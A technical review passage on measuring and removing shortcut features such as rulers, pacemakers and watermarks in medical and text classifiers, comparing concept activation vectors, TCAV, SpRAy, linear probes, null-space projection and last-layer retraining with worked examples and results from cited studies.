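A model can encode an artifact even if the AUROC at one layer is low. Pahde and colleagues found that CAVs from layers near the output could detect pacemakers in radiographs, while CAVs from earlier layers failed. Errors in the artifact labels can also distort the AUROC. The team checked the images with the highest bias scores but no artifact label and found rulers and pacemakers that the annotators had missed.

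The score is most useful for finding unlabelled artifacts. Developers can inspect the highest-scoring images, correct the labels, fit the CAV again and repeat. This gives them a reliable count of the images with rulers in each diagnosis, which is evidence of whether rulers correlate with diagnosis.

There is a second way to compute the vector, called a pattern-CAV:

h = covariance of a(x) and t, divided by the variance of t.

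For a yes-or-no label, the pattern vector equals the average activations of images with the ruler minus the average of those without it. It can point in a different direction from the classifier's weight vector, because the weights also cancel out unrelated variation that would make the two groups harder to separate. Pahde and colleagues recommend the weight vector for detecting a feature and the pattern vector for removing one, so a file should state which vector each number refers to.

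### Attribution share and overlap

If R(p) is the relevance of pixel p, meaning the share of the output that a heatmap assigns to it, and the mask M contains the pixels that show the artifact, then

attribution share = sum of R(p) over the pixels in M ÷ sum of R(p) over all pixels.

Relevance can be negative, so the developer has to state how the calculation treats negative values.

The share depends on the artifact's size. If a heatmap is spread evenly over the picture, 5% of its total falls on a ruler that covers 5% of the picture, and 40% falls on a dark frame that covers 40%. A share of 40% would therefore be alarming for the ruler but not for the frame.

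To measure overlap, developers turn the heatmap into a yes-or-no map B by applying a threshold, then compare it with the mask:

intersection over union (IoU) = pixels in both B and M ÷ pixels in either.

IoU also falls when the heatmap covers only part of the artifact. Pahde and colleagues added a dark circular frame, like the view through a microscope, to skin photographs. IoU was consistently low because the models responded mainly to the edge of the circle rather than the whole dark area. A low IoU can therefore mean that the model uses a different part of the artifact than people marked.

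The same two formulas can measure different things, depending on which output the heatmap explains. In their localisation experiment, Pahde and colleagues produced heatmaps of the bias score s(x). These show where in the picture the evidence for the artifact lies, so they help assess whether the model encodes it. To judge corrections, the team used heatmaps of the model's prediction, which help assess whether the model relies on the artifact. A developer could truthfully report that 90% of the attribution in a bias-score heatmap falls on the ruler, even if the model's diagnosis doesn't depend on rulers at all.

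Neither formula works for an artifact that affects the whole image. The team reported no attribution share for radiographs they had artificially brightened, because every pixel had changed.

### Clusters of explanations

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) automatically clusters the heatmaps for one class by computing the distance between every pair and grouping similar ones. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to find the padding around aeroplane pictures. A small group far from the rest may consist of cases that the model classifies by a shortcut. It may also be a rare but medically valid pattern, so someone has to look at the group.

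SpRAy gives evidence about reliance because its heatmaps explain the model's output, but it only flags a set of cases as suspicious and does not measure how much the output depends on the feature. It works on pixel heatmaps only if the artifact appears in roughly the same place each time. In Pahde and colleagues' skin-lesion model, clustering pixel heatmaps isolated the dark circular frames, but photographs with rulers were scattered. The rulers formed a group only when the team clustered relevance values from inside the network, which depend less on position.

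SpRAy's outlier search can miss a very common artifact because the artifact isn't unusual. The same team added constant noise to half of the electrocardiograms that showed one heart condition. These recordings formed a clear cluster, but it looked like normal behaviour for that class rather than an outlier. Finding no outliers with SpRAy is therefore weak evidence that a model has no shortcut, particularly a dominant one.

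### The TCAV score

TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, comes closest to the question of reliance. It asks whether the output for a class, such as melanoma, would rise if the activations moved slightly in the direction of the CAV. For each case, the developer takes the gradient of the output with respect to the activations, which gives the direction of steepest increase, and multiplies it by the CAV:

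TCAV = share of cases for which gradient(x) · h > 0.

A TCAV score of 1 means that a step towards "ruler" raises the melanoma output in every case, and a score of 0 means that it never does. At 0.5, increases and decreases are equally common, which developers read as no net influence. Pahde and colleagues report the distance from 0.5, ΔTCAV = |TCAV − 0.5|, which ranges from 0 to 0.5.

TCAV depends only on the sign of each effect. If a ruler raised every melanoma probability by 0.0001, TCAV would be 1. If it caused large increases and equally many large decreases, ΔTCAV would be zero, even though the ruler could change many decisions.

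The problem is worst at the last layer, where the gradient is the layer's weight vector w for every input. TCAV is therefore 1 if w · h is positive and 0 otherwise, and ΔTCAV is at its maximum of 0.5 however small the effect. Even when w · h is exactly zero, TCAV is 0 unless the software treats zeros separately. An extreme value at this layer shows at most the direction of influence.

TCAV also tests the effect of an infinitesimal step along an estimated direction, while a real ruler shifts the activations by a finite amount, possibly in a different direction. A TCAV score far from 0.5 is a reason to test the model with and without rulers, but it doesn't measure how many diagnoses rulers change.

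### False alarms and misses

To find out how often such methods err, researchers need models whose reliance they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built them for three tasks: estimating bone age from hand radiographs, grading arthritis in knee radiographs and recognising dog breeds. They added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then confirmed the effect by adding the signal to new images:

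spurious score = share of images, among those not assigned to the class without the signal, that the model assigns to it once the signal is added.

This score is a flip rate in one direction, so it measures reliance itself. The team called a model spurious if its score exceeded 0.85 and normal if its score stayed below 0.1 for all signals and classes. A partly corrected model could score anywhere between those thresholds, a range the experiment did not cover.

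The team tested four heatmap methods on both kinds of model. They used an image-similarity index to compare each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. They regard scores of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. On hand radiographs with the tag, the spurious model's heatmaps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so the methods found a visible signal that the researchers knew about. But the normal model's heatmaps scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so they also highlighted the tag, although the model hardly used it.

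The two models were even harder to tell apart on dog photographs. With the plain gradient, the simplest heatmap method, the normal model matched the ideal tag heatmap better than the spurious model did (0.76 against 0.71). So a heatmap that highlights a ruler after correction could be a false alarm.

None of the four heatmap methods reliably revealed when a model used the blurred background, which has no distinct shape. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, and it didn't raise false alarms on normal models, but it struggled with the blur even when they tested for it directly. When they tested only medically valid concepts, TCAV's results for spurious and normal models were statistically indistinguishable, so a developer who doesn't think to test for a spurious feature, such as a ruler, won't find it with TCAV.

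Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants saw heatmaps, TCAV scores, a list of influential training images or only the model's predictions, and the researchers warned half of the groups about possible spurious signals. None of the unwarned groups clearly rejected the spurious model. Their median answer was 3 with any explanation and 4 with predictions alone. Among the warned participants, only those who saw TCAV scores clearly rejected the model, with a median of 2.

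An assessor checking a correction has an easier task, because the spurious feature is already known. This removes the main cause of misses in the experiment, but not the false alarms on heatmaps or the poor detection of diffuse artifacts such as scanner brightness.

Heatmaps did better on known features in a later test on audio. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) used five tasks in which a model has to detect or count a sound, such as a spoken word or a drum beat, at a known time. They masked short segments of a recording thousands of times, measured how the model's output changed, and fitted a second model to estimate each segment's importance. On the spoken-word task, every method they compared almost always ranked the segments containing the word above the rest, with an average AUC close to 1.

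The researchers applied the explanation methods only to recordings that contained the sound and that the model had classified correctly or, for the harder tasks, confidently. The five tasks therefore measure how well the methods locate a sound that the model very probably uses, but not how often they highlight a sound that the model ignores, which was the problem in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment.

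Bolaños and colleagues also tested faithfulness scores, a popular substitute when the correct answers aren't known. These scores rate an explanation by how far the model's output falls when the segments marked as important are masked. On the drum recordings, the method with the best faithfulness score was the worst at locating the drum beats. Faithfulness can therefore reverse the ranking of methods, so a high score doesn't prove that a heatmap is accurate.

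### Thirteen detectors on the same data

Cajas and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison, testing 13 detectors that included probes, clustering, statistical tests and fairness measures. All of them work on embeddings, the vectors of activations that a network produces for each image. They first created artificial embeddings in which two groups of patients differed by a known amount, or not at all. Twelve of the detectors could run on these data.

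Three of the methods flagged a shortcut in every dataset that had none, so a positive result from any of them is not evidence of a shortcut. These were a method that looks for a main direction of bias, one that searches for small sets of inputs sufficient for a prediction, and demographic parity, which compares how often each group receives a positive prediction. Two more became equally unreliable with longer vectors, one from 256 dimensions and the other at 512.

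Probes did much better. With 1,000 cases and 128 dimensions, they raised no false alarms and found every shortcut of moderate size or larger (a shift of at least 0.5 standard deviations in the affected dimensions), but they missed all the small ones (a shift of 0.2). The toolkit's own remedy, requiring at least seven of the twelve detectors to agree, eliminated the false alarms but also missed all the small shortcuts.

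The team then tested embeddings of real chest radiographs from two American collections, using seven networks on one and four on the other. Probes flagged the patient's sex in nine of the eleven combinations of network and collection. They never flagged race, although other detectors flagged it every time. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the networks encode sex along a simple direction and race in a more distributed form that a probe cannot easily separate. They warn that an auditor who relies mainly on linear probes could wrongly conclude that a model is safe with respect to race.

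The claim that the probes missed something depends partly on the other detectors being right, and some of those detectors flag everything. In the second collection, five of the 13 detectors flagged race for each network. For three of the four networks, excluding the three detectors that flag everything leaves only a clustering method and a frequency-based method. The frequency-based method flagged every empty dataset at 512 dimensions, and at least one of these networks produces vectors of 768 dimensions. It is still plausible that the probes missed something, because earlier research had shown that models can predict race from chest radiographs. But the comparison is better evidence that the detectors disagree than that any one of them is right about race.

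Cajas and colleagues caution that, for all 13, finding an attribute in the embeddings does not necessarily mean that the model relies on it or that patients suffer harm. They write that a positive result calls for further investigation.

### Encoded but unused

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested last-layer retraining on Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs pasted onto landscapes. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so a model can use the background as a shortcut. One network trained on such data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% with landscape backgrounds and 93.7% when the same birds were shown against plain grey. It had learned to recognise the birds, but the background overrode that evidence in the final decision.

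The researchers then retrained the last layer on a small set with the same number of images for each combination of bird and background. They did the same on three other benchmarks. The table gives the accuracy before and after retraining, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Task | Spurious feature | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
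| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of a comment | Groups mentioned | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

Worst-group accuracy rose on all four, by 18 percentage points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA, though average accuracy fell somewhat. Only the last layer's weights changed, so the activations feeding that layer stayed the same. The old model could have used the background only if those activations carried information about it, so that information was still there after the correction. A probe trained on those activations would have the same accuracy before and after the correction, and a CAV from the same layer or any earlier one would have the same AUROC.

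In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues found a valid feature that a network encoded but did not use. Each image had a simple digit in its upper half and a harder picture, such as a coat or a dress, in its lower half. During training, the digit always matched the label. When the two halves conflicted, the network followed the digit and had 0% accuracy in its worst group. But a new classifier trained on the network's activations recognised the lower picture with high accuracy.

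High probe accuracy after correction does not prove that the correction failed. For example, the toolkit *ShortKit-ML* offers last-layer retraining as a remedy and evaluates remedies by rerunning its detectors on the embeddings. If those embeddings come from the frozen part of the network, retraining does not change them, so a probe's result cannot improve however well the retraining worked.

Scores related to how much a model relies on a feature can also remain high when the feature has little effect. Pahde and colleagues corrected a radiograph model that had learned to associate brightness with an enlarged heart, using a method that subtracts the CAV only when an image seems to contain the artifact. Afterwards ΔTCAV was 0.30 out of a maximum of 0.5, but accuracy was 0.76 on images with added brightness and 0.81 on clean ones. That gap may still be too large for a hospital, but ΔTCAV would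 not have shown its size.

A feature left in the activations may still be harmful. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the same method to skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in their data had coloured patches stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers pasted patches into malignant images to create the missing combination.

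Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without patches from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered accuracy on benign lesions without patches from 94.3% to 77.7%, making them the new worst group. Worst-group accuracy, usually defined as the lowest accuracy of any group, therefore rose by 13 points, not the 21 points gained on malignant lesions without patches.

The new last layer gave zero weight to 96% of the activations, including some that responded mainly to patches. But it kept others that responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. Heatmaps of the retrained model still highlighted patches in some images. Le and colleagues concede that the heatmaps may be inaccurate, and the false alarms reported by Adebayo and colleagues are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

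The accuracy figures are harder to dismiss. Judging by the number of images in each set, the 479 malignant test images with patches appear to be copies of the 479 without. Before retraining, the model correctly classified 65.0% of the patched lesions and 64.4% of the unpatched ones. After retraining, the figures were 98.6% and 85.8%. If the images are copies, adding a patch changed the retrained model's decision to "malignant" for at least 12.8% of these lesions. This is the opposite of what the model would have learned from the training data.

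## Why a good detector can produce a failed correction

Developers often build a correction on a detector. They fit a probe or a concept activation vector (CAV) that separates photographs with rulers from photographs without them, then subtract its direction from the activations or penalise the model for responding to it. The vector with the highest AUROC can be a poor choice for this, because the direction that best separates the two groups of photographs can differ widely from the direction in which a ruler moves the activations. When the two differ, the correction leaves part of the ruler's effect in place, and it can make a model that ignored rulers start to respond to them.

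### A model with two activations

Suppose a layer has only two activations, one that responds to straight edges and one that responds to the irregular border of a lesion. A ruler raises the first by 1 and doesn't change the second, so it shifts the activations by d = (1, 0). Both activations also vary between photographs for reasons unrelated to rulers. This noise is normally distributed with variance 1 in each activation. The noise in the two has a correlation of 0.8 because a sharp photograph raises both.

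The simplest detector uses only the first activation, which is the direction of the mean difference between photographs with and without rulers. The two groups lie one standard deviation apart in this direction, and the AUROC is 0.76.

A better detector subtracts 0.8 times the second activation from the first. The second activation contains no information about rulers by itself, but it indicates how sharp the photograph is, and therefore how much of the first activation is due to sharpness. The subtraction keeps the ruler's contribution at 1 and reduces the variance of the noise to

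1 − 2(0.8)(0.8) + 0.8² = 0.36.

The two groups now lie 1.67 standard deviations apart, and the AUROC rises to 0.88, the highest any linear detector can reach on these data. This detector's direction is (1, −0.8), which is 39 degrees away from the ruler's shift.

To project a direction out, a developer scales the vector to length 1, calls it h, and replaces every a with a − (h·a)h. With the better detector, the ruler's shift becomes

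(1, 0) − (1/1.64)(1, −0.8) = (0.39, 0.49).

This vector has a length of 0.62, so 62% of the shift remains. Projecting out the mean difference would have left none of it.

The old detector now returns the same value for every photograph, so its AUROC is exactly 0.50. The same would be true of any vector a developer projected out, even one unrelated to rulers. A new detector fitted to the corrected activations has an AUROC of 0.63.

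How much the remaining shift matters depends on the rest of the model. With last-layer weights w, a ruler changes the output by w·d before the correction and by

w·d − (w·h)(h·d)

after it. The table applies this to four possible outputs.

| What the output uses | Ruler's effect before | After projecting out the better detector | After projecting out the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First activation | 1 | 0.39 | 0 |
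| Sum of both | 1 | 0.88 | 0 |
| First minus 0.8 × second | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second activation | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |

The better detector gives a complete correction only for the model whose weights match its own. For the model that adds the two activations, it removes barely an eighth of the effect. The result is worse for the model in the last row, which judged lesions by their border and ignored rulers before the correction. The projection replaces its second activation with 0.49 times the first plus 0.61 times the second, so a ruler now raises its output by about half a standard deviation.

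### Filters and patterns

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, an earlier paper from the group behind *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, tested whether this happens in real networks. They call the weight vector of a linear classifier a filter and the mean difference a pattern. Both come from a regression, but the regressions run in opposite directions:

- Filter: predict the label from the activations, t ≈ h·a + b.
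- Pattern: predict each activation from the label, a ≈ t·h + b.

The first regression fits better when it uses the second activation to cancel noise. In the second regression, sharpness is an error that the label cannot predict, so it averages out.

The paper includes a proof that the tilt is systematic. If the first activation has a weight of 1, the detector with the least noise gives the second a weight of minus the covariance divided by the second activation's variance, which is −0.8 in the example. Logistic regression and support vector machines both favour the less noisy detector, so a developer can't remove the tilt by collecting more photographs.

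The result also depends on the units of the activations. If someone multiplies the first activation by 1,000, the ruler's shift and the pattern both become (1000, 0). The first weight of an unpenalised logistic regression shrinks by the same factor, so the weights become a multiple of (0.001, −0.8). That filter still has an AUROC of 0.88, but it is almost perpendicular to the shift, so projecting it out would leave almost all of the effect. Developers can avoid this by scaling the activations first, but Pahde and colleagues say that developers commonly neglect to do so.

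The team trained three kinds of network on data with features they controlled. They put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019, brightened 20% of the hand radiographs in one of five age groups, and generated pictures of artificial birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape. Because they could produce the same image with and without the feature, they could measure the true shift in each image's activations and compare its direction with each vector.

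In VGG16, one of the three networks, patterns matched the true shift better than filters did at all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. As expected, the filters were better at separating images with the feature from images without it. Scaling the activations brought the filters closer to the true shift, but not as close as the patterns were.

A tilted filter also distorts the TCAV score, which depends on the sign of w·h. In the two-activation example, w·h is negative for the better detector when the model uses only the second activation. TCAV is therefore 0 and ΔTCAV is 0.5, its maximum, even though rulers don't affect the model's output. In a similar simulation by Pahde and colleagues, the filter's estimate of a model's sensitivity varied with the direction of the noise, while the pattern's estimate was always zero, the correct value.

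To correct the models, the team then fine-tuned them with a penalty on the square of gradient · h, which discourages the output from responding to a small step along the vector. The table gives the fine-tuned models' accuracy on clean images and on the same images with the artifact added to each.

| Artifact and network | With artifact: uncorrected | With artifact: SVM filter | With artifact: pattern | Clean: uncorrected | Clean: pattern |
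|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp, VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Timestamp, ResNet18 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Timestamp, EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Brightness, VGG16 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Brightness, ResNet18 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Brightness, EfficientNet-B0 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

In five of the six rows, the pattern also did better than the three other filters the team tried. The exception was ResNet18 on brightened radiographs, where the team suspects that other relevant signals correlated with the artifact's direction. The contrast was clearest for VGG16 with the timestamp, where the filter recovered 8 percentage points of lost accuracy and the pattern recovered 41, though a timestamp still lowered the corrected model's accuracy by 11 points. The timestamp still heavily affected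 EfficientNet-B0 whichever vector the team used.

The effects were smaller for real artifacts. When the team pasted rulers into skin images, VGG16's accuracy was 0.72 before correction, 0.74 after correction with the SVM filter and 0.79 with the pattern, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 0.83 to 0.82. For pen marks, no vector raised accuracy above its starting value of 0.75. The researchers cut out the artifacts using masks estimated by software, which they warn makes the test prone to error.

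### When rulers go together with melanomas

The two-activation example favors the mean difference because its rulers are unrelated to anything else in the photograph. In data from which a model learns a shortcut, rulers are correlated with the diagnosis, so the mean difference also tilts away from the ruler direction.

Take the earlier example of a dataset with as many melanomas as moles, and rulers beside 80% of the melanomas and 10% of the moles. Melanomas then make up 89% of the photographs with rulers and 18% of those without. If a melanoma shifts the activations by m, the mean difference is

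d + (0.89 − 0.18)m = d + 0.71m.

Projecting out this vector removes some of the evidence for melanoma and leaves some of the ruler's shift. Suppose a model's output depends only on m, and d and m are perpendicular and equally long. After the projection, a melanoma raises the output by only two thirds as much as before. A ruler, which previously had no effect, now lowers the output by nearly half the amount that a melanoma originally raised it.

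Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, therefore recommend computing the vector within a single class, for example from melanomas with rulers and melanomas without. Both groups then have the same diagnosis, so the diagnosis does not affect the vector. This requires enough photographs with and without the spurious feature in that class, which may be hard to find when the correlation is strong.

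A probe can pick up the diagnosis even when this doesn't help it detect rulers. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, under the conditions most favourable to the probe. They studied text classifiers, but the argument applies equally to rulers. They assumed that some activations depend only on the ruler and others only on the lesion, and that the ruler activations alone are enough to identify every ruler correctly. Using the lesion activations therefore doesn't make the probe more accurate.

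A probe that already separates "ruler" from "no ruler" cases perfectly can still gain a wider margin, which is the distance between its boundary and the nearest cases. Training a support vector machine means finding the boundary with the widest margin, and logistic regression tends towards the same solution when the two groups are perfectly separable. Only the nearest cases limit the margin. If the lesion activations also separate those few cases into "ruler" and "no ruler", giving these activations a little weight moves the cases further from the boundary. Training therefore does so, and the probe's direction tilts towards the diagnosis. As a result, a probe with 100% accuracy may be a poor guide to what a developer should remove.

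### Projecting until the probe fails

In a common method called iterative null-space projection (INLP), developers train a probe for the unwanted feature, project out the direction it finds, and repeat with a new probe on what is left until no probe succeeds. Kumar and colleagues show that the first projection already mixes the unwanted feature with the valid ones, as in the last row of the four-output table, and that later projections can't undo the mixing. Each further step normally removes more from the activations, and after enough steps the probe fails because nothing is left for any classifier to use.

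They tested this on three collections of real text and one artificial one:

- MultiNLI: does one sentence contradict another? The unwanted feature is the presence of negation words such as "never".
- Twitter-PAN16: does a tweet mention another user? The unwanted feature is the author's gender.
- Twitter-AAE: is a tweet's sentiment positive or negative? The unwanted feature is the author's race.
- Synthetic-Text: does a sentence contain a number word? The unwanted feature is the sentence's length.

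For each, the researchers trained a clean classifier on examples that all had the same value of the unwanted feature, so the classifier could not learn to use it. A sound removal method should not change such a classifier. They then ran INLP on versions of the data in which the feature agreed with the task label in 50% of cases (no correlation) to nearly all cases.

INLP made the clean classifiers much less accurate. On the artificial text, accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%) at every level of correlation, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell to chance at every level except zero correlation. On the two Twitter collections, it dropped below 60% wherever there was a correlation.

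Developers can stop INLP as soon as accuracy on the main task begins to fall. The researchers could check this rule with a paired test on the artificial text, because they could change a sentence's length without changing the answer. At 80% agreement, accuracy began to drop at the seventh projection. By then, changing the length altered the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had for the original classifier, so stopping there left the model more dependent on sentence length than it was before the correction.

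The same experiment undermines amnesic probing, in which researchers remove a feature with INLP and treat a fall in accuracy as evidence that the model used it. Accuracy also fell for the clean classifiers, which ignored the feature, so researchers using this method would have wrongly concluded that every one of them relied on it.

### A probe at chance and a model that still uses the feature

Adversarial training has a similar weakness, although it doesn't subtract a fixed direction. Kumar and colleagues prove that the second classifier can fail to predict whether a ruler is present even when the model still relies on the ruler.

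Each photograph has a value e for the evidence of melanoma in the lesion and a value r, which is 1 if the photograph contains a ruler and −1 if it doesn't. A network can pass on either e alone or e + 0.5r.

| Photograph | e | r | e + 0.5r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline melanoma with a ruler | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Obvious melanoma without a ruler | 3 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Borderline mole without a ruler | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |
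| Obvious mole with a ruler | −3 | 1 | −2.5 |

Both versions classify all four lesions correctly with a threshold of zero. A probe that predicts "ruler" above zero and "no ruler" below it is right for two of the four photographs with either version. Moving the threshold doesn't distinguish the versions either, because both rank the four photographs in the same order.

Yet the second version relies on the ruler. Adding a ruler to a photograph raises the value by 1, which moves a borderline mole from −1.5 to −0.5 and would cause a slightly less clear one to be classified as a melanoma. Training favours this version because the nearest cases lie 1.5 from the threshold instead of 1. The shortcut moves borderline lesions further from the threshold, and the obvious ones can move a little closer and still be classified correctly.

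This is a theoretical possibility, and the proof assumes a simple linear network on top of fixed activations. The researchers' experiments did not make those assumptions, and the probes' accuracy did not fall to chance. On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the probe's accuracy to roughly the rate at which the presence of negation words matched the contradiction label. A perfect correction would have left the probe at about the same accuracy, because knowing whether two sentences contradict each other is enough to predict negation that well. The probe's accuracy therefore could not show whether the correction had worked.

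To find out, the researchers used accuracy in the groups where the correlation breaks down, such as contradictions without negation words. Their spuriousness score is

|1 − (model's accuracy in those groups ÷ a clean model's accuracy in the same groups)|.

The score is zero for a model that does as well there as one that never learned the shortcut. On the artificial text, it agreed well with the paired test (correlation 0.83). Adversarial training reduced the score on MultiNLI but left it well above zero, and made no significant difference on the two Twitter collections. On the artificial text, the model scored zero after ordinary training but not after adversarial training, so the correction introduced a problem.

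These results are relevant to the adversarial training that Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tried on skin images, which recovered most of the accuracy lost to rulers. The method can work, but a developer can't tell whether it has worked from the second classifier's failure.

### What later methods repair

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any removal method based on a probe will fail in similar ways. Later work has answered parts of this criticism. Using the pattern instead of the filter avoids the tilt caused by noise, and computing the pattern within one class avoids much of the tilt caused by the diagnosis. Neither step helps with adversarial training, because the developer does not choose a vector.

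*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) instead fits the detector to the model's own decisions. It collects images from different classes that the model gives the same label, such as melanomas and moles that it classifies as melanoma. It then searches for a small set of directions for which the frozen last layer still predicts that label when it receives only the part of the activations along them. Finally, it retrains the last layer so that the complete activations still lead to the right class but this part alone no longer does.

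This addresses the mismatch because a direction that the last layer ignores can't produce the answer. Even a classifier that detects rulers almost perfectly would be no use here if its direction had no influence on the diagnosis. The method also needs no ruler labels, but this means it has no information about which features are spurious. Some moles look like melanomas for good medical reasons, so the directions they share with real melanomas may include valid evidence. A developer using the method to correct for rulers would still need to show that it found rulers.

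Kumar and colleagues also propose testing any removal method by running it on a clean model and checking whether the model starts to use the feature. This test is easy for a developer who can train such a model, and it catches the failure in the last row of the four-output table. Their other suggestion is to train on pairs of cases that differ only in the unwanted feature, instead of using probes. How well that works depends on whether the pairs cover the forms the feature takes in practice.

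### Labels that come from a detector

Most correction methods, including projection, gradient penalties and adversarial training, require labels that show which training images contain the feature. Developers rarely have these labels and may use a detection method to produce them. Delzer and Bender tested the effect of doing this by correcting the same biased models twice, once with the true labels and once with labels they derived from SpRAy's clusters of heatmaps.

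They deliberately made the task hard. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation, and in one or both classes the shortcut gave the right answer 98% of the time. The rare groups, where it gave the wrong answer, had 8 training images and 2 validation images each. The unwanted feature was background brightness in Squares (an artificial dataset), watermark opacity in pictures of smiling and unsmiling people, gender in a hair colour task, and the colour cast of a hospital's slides in Camelyon17 (breast cancer tissue). In a fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, the correlation between size and maturity occurred naturally.

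SpRAy labelled background brightness almost perfectly but gave no usable labels for gender. In the version of the smiling dataset with two rare groups, it labelled 30 of the unsmiling faces as having an opaque watermark, but only 6 of them (20%) did. If a developer computed a pattern from those labels within that class, it would contain only about 19% of the watermark's true shift. The rest of the pattern would reflect whatever else the 30 pictures had in common.

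Some of the clusters were unrelated to the intended feature. A few Camelyon17 slides had a black bar across part of the image, and SpRAy grouped slides by the bar instead of the colour cast. In the hair-colour dataset, it often grouped photos by their background. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers drew most clusters by hand on plots of the heatmaps, after trying many settings. They knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have obtained the same results.

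The table shows the mean of the four group accuracies, in per cent, first with the true labels and then with SpRAy's. It covers the datasets for which SpRAy's labels were good enough to use.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Projection | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
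| Squares, one rare group | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
| Smiling, two rare groups | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, one rare group | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

Group DRO trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups where it does worst. Projection and the gradient penalty both depend on a CAV. Pahde and colleagues used the gradient penalty.

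Retraining, group DRO and projection still improved on the uncorrected model every time when they used SpRAy's labels, though in some cases by about one point. The gradient penalty was the least stable. It had the best results on Squares, but on the follicles it gained 7 points with true labels and lost 4 with SpRAy's.

Poor labels can't explain all of this. On the first Squares dataset, SpRAy's labels were almost identical to the true ones, yet the gradient penalty's results with the two sets of labels differ by 7 points. Delzer and Bender attribute such swings mainly to the validation data. They chose settings by the mean group accuracy on the validation images, where accuracy on a group of two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. One image in such a group therefore moves the mean by 12.5 points, which is more than the difference between most of the methods they compared.

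The tiny groups especially hurt last-layer retraining. To balance the groups, the researchers had to cut each one to 8 images, or 32 in all. In most cases the biased model already classified those 32 correctly, because it had memorised them in training, so it had almost nothing to learn from them in retraining. Retraining did much better on the follicles, where each group had 93 images. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend retraining on images that the model hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender decided against this to keep the comparison equal.

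A fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), did best overall and needs no labels for the feature. It uses software to alter each image until the model changes its answer. An expert then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image goes into the training data with its original label. When the other methods used true labels, CFKD had the highest mean group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, including the first Squares dataset, where it reached 94.5%. It brought no improvement on Camelyon17 with one rare group.

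There are two reasons to discount CFKD's lead somewhat. The researchers replaced the expert with a second model they had trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD information the other methods lacked, and Bender is one of the method's developers. But the result fits the rest of the evidence. CFKD relies on someone who knows the right answer to judge individual cases, and it doesn't need a vector that represents the feature.

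### Collateral damage

A projection removes valid evidence by the same arithmetic as it removes a ruler's effect. If a melanoma shifts the activations by m, its effect on the output changes from w·m to

w·m − (w·h)(h·m).

The projection preserves the evidence's effect on the output if m is perpendicular to h or if w·h is zero, but in the second case the output doesn't change, so nothing has been corrected. Delzer and Bender note that valid and spurious features may well not be perpendicular, especially in small datasets or in networks that mix features.

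The projection also changes photographs without a ruler. To limit this effect, developers usually set the component along h to the average for clean images instead of zero. A typical clean photograph then hardly changes, but one that differs from the average along h loses that difference, even if it was evidence about the lesion. The same projection also applies to all diagnoses, although a feature that is spurious for one may be valid for another. For example, a pacemaker is valid evidence for heart failure but not for pneumonia. Developers can restrict the correction to particular classes if they use a gradient penalty instead.

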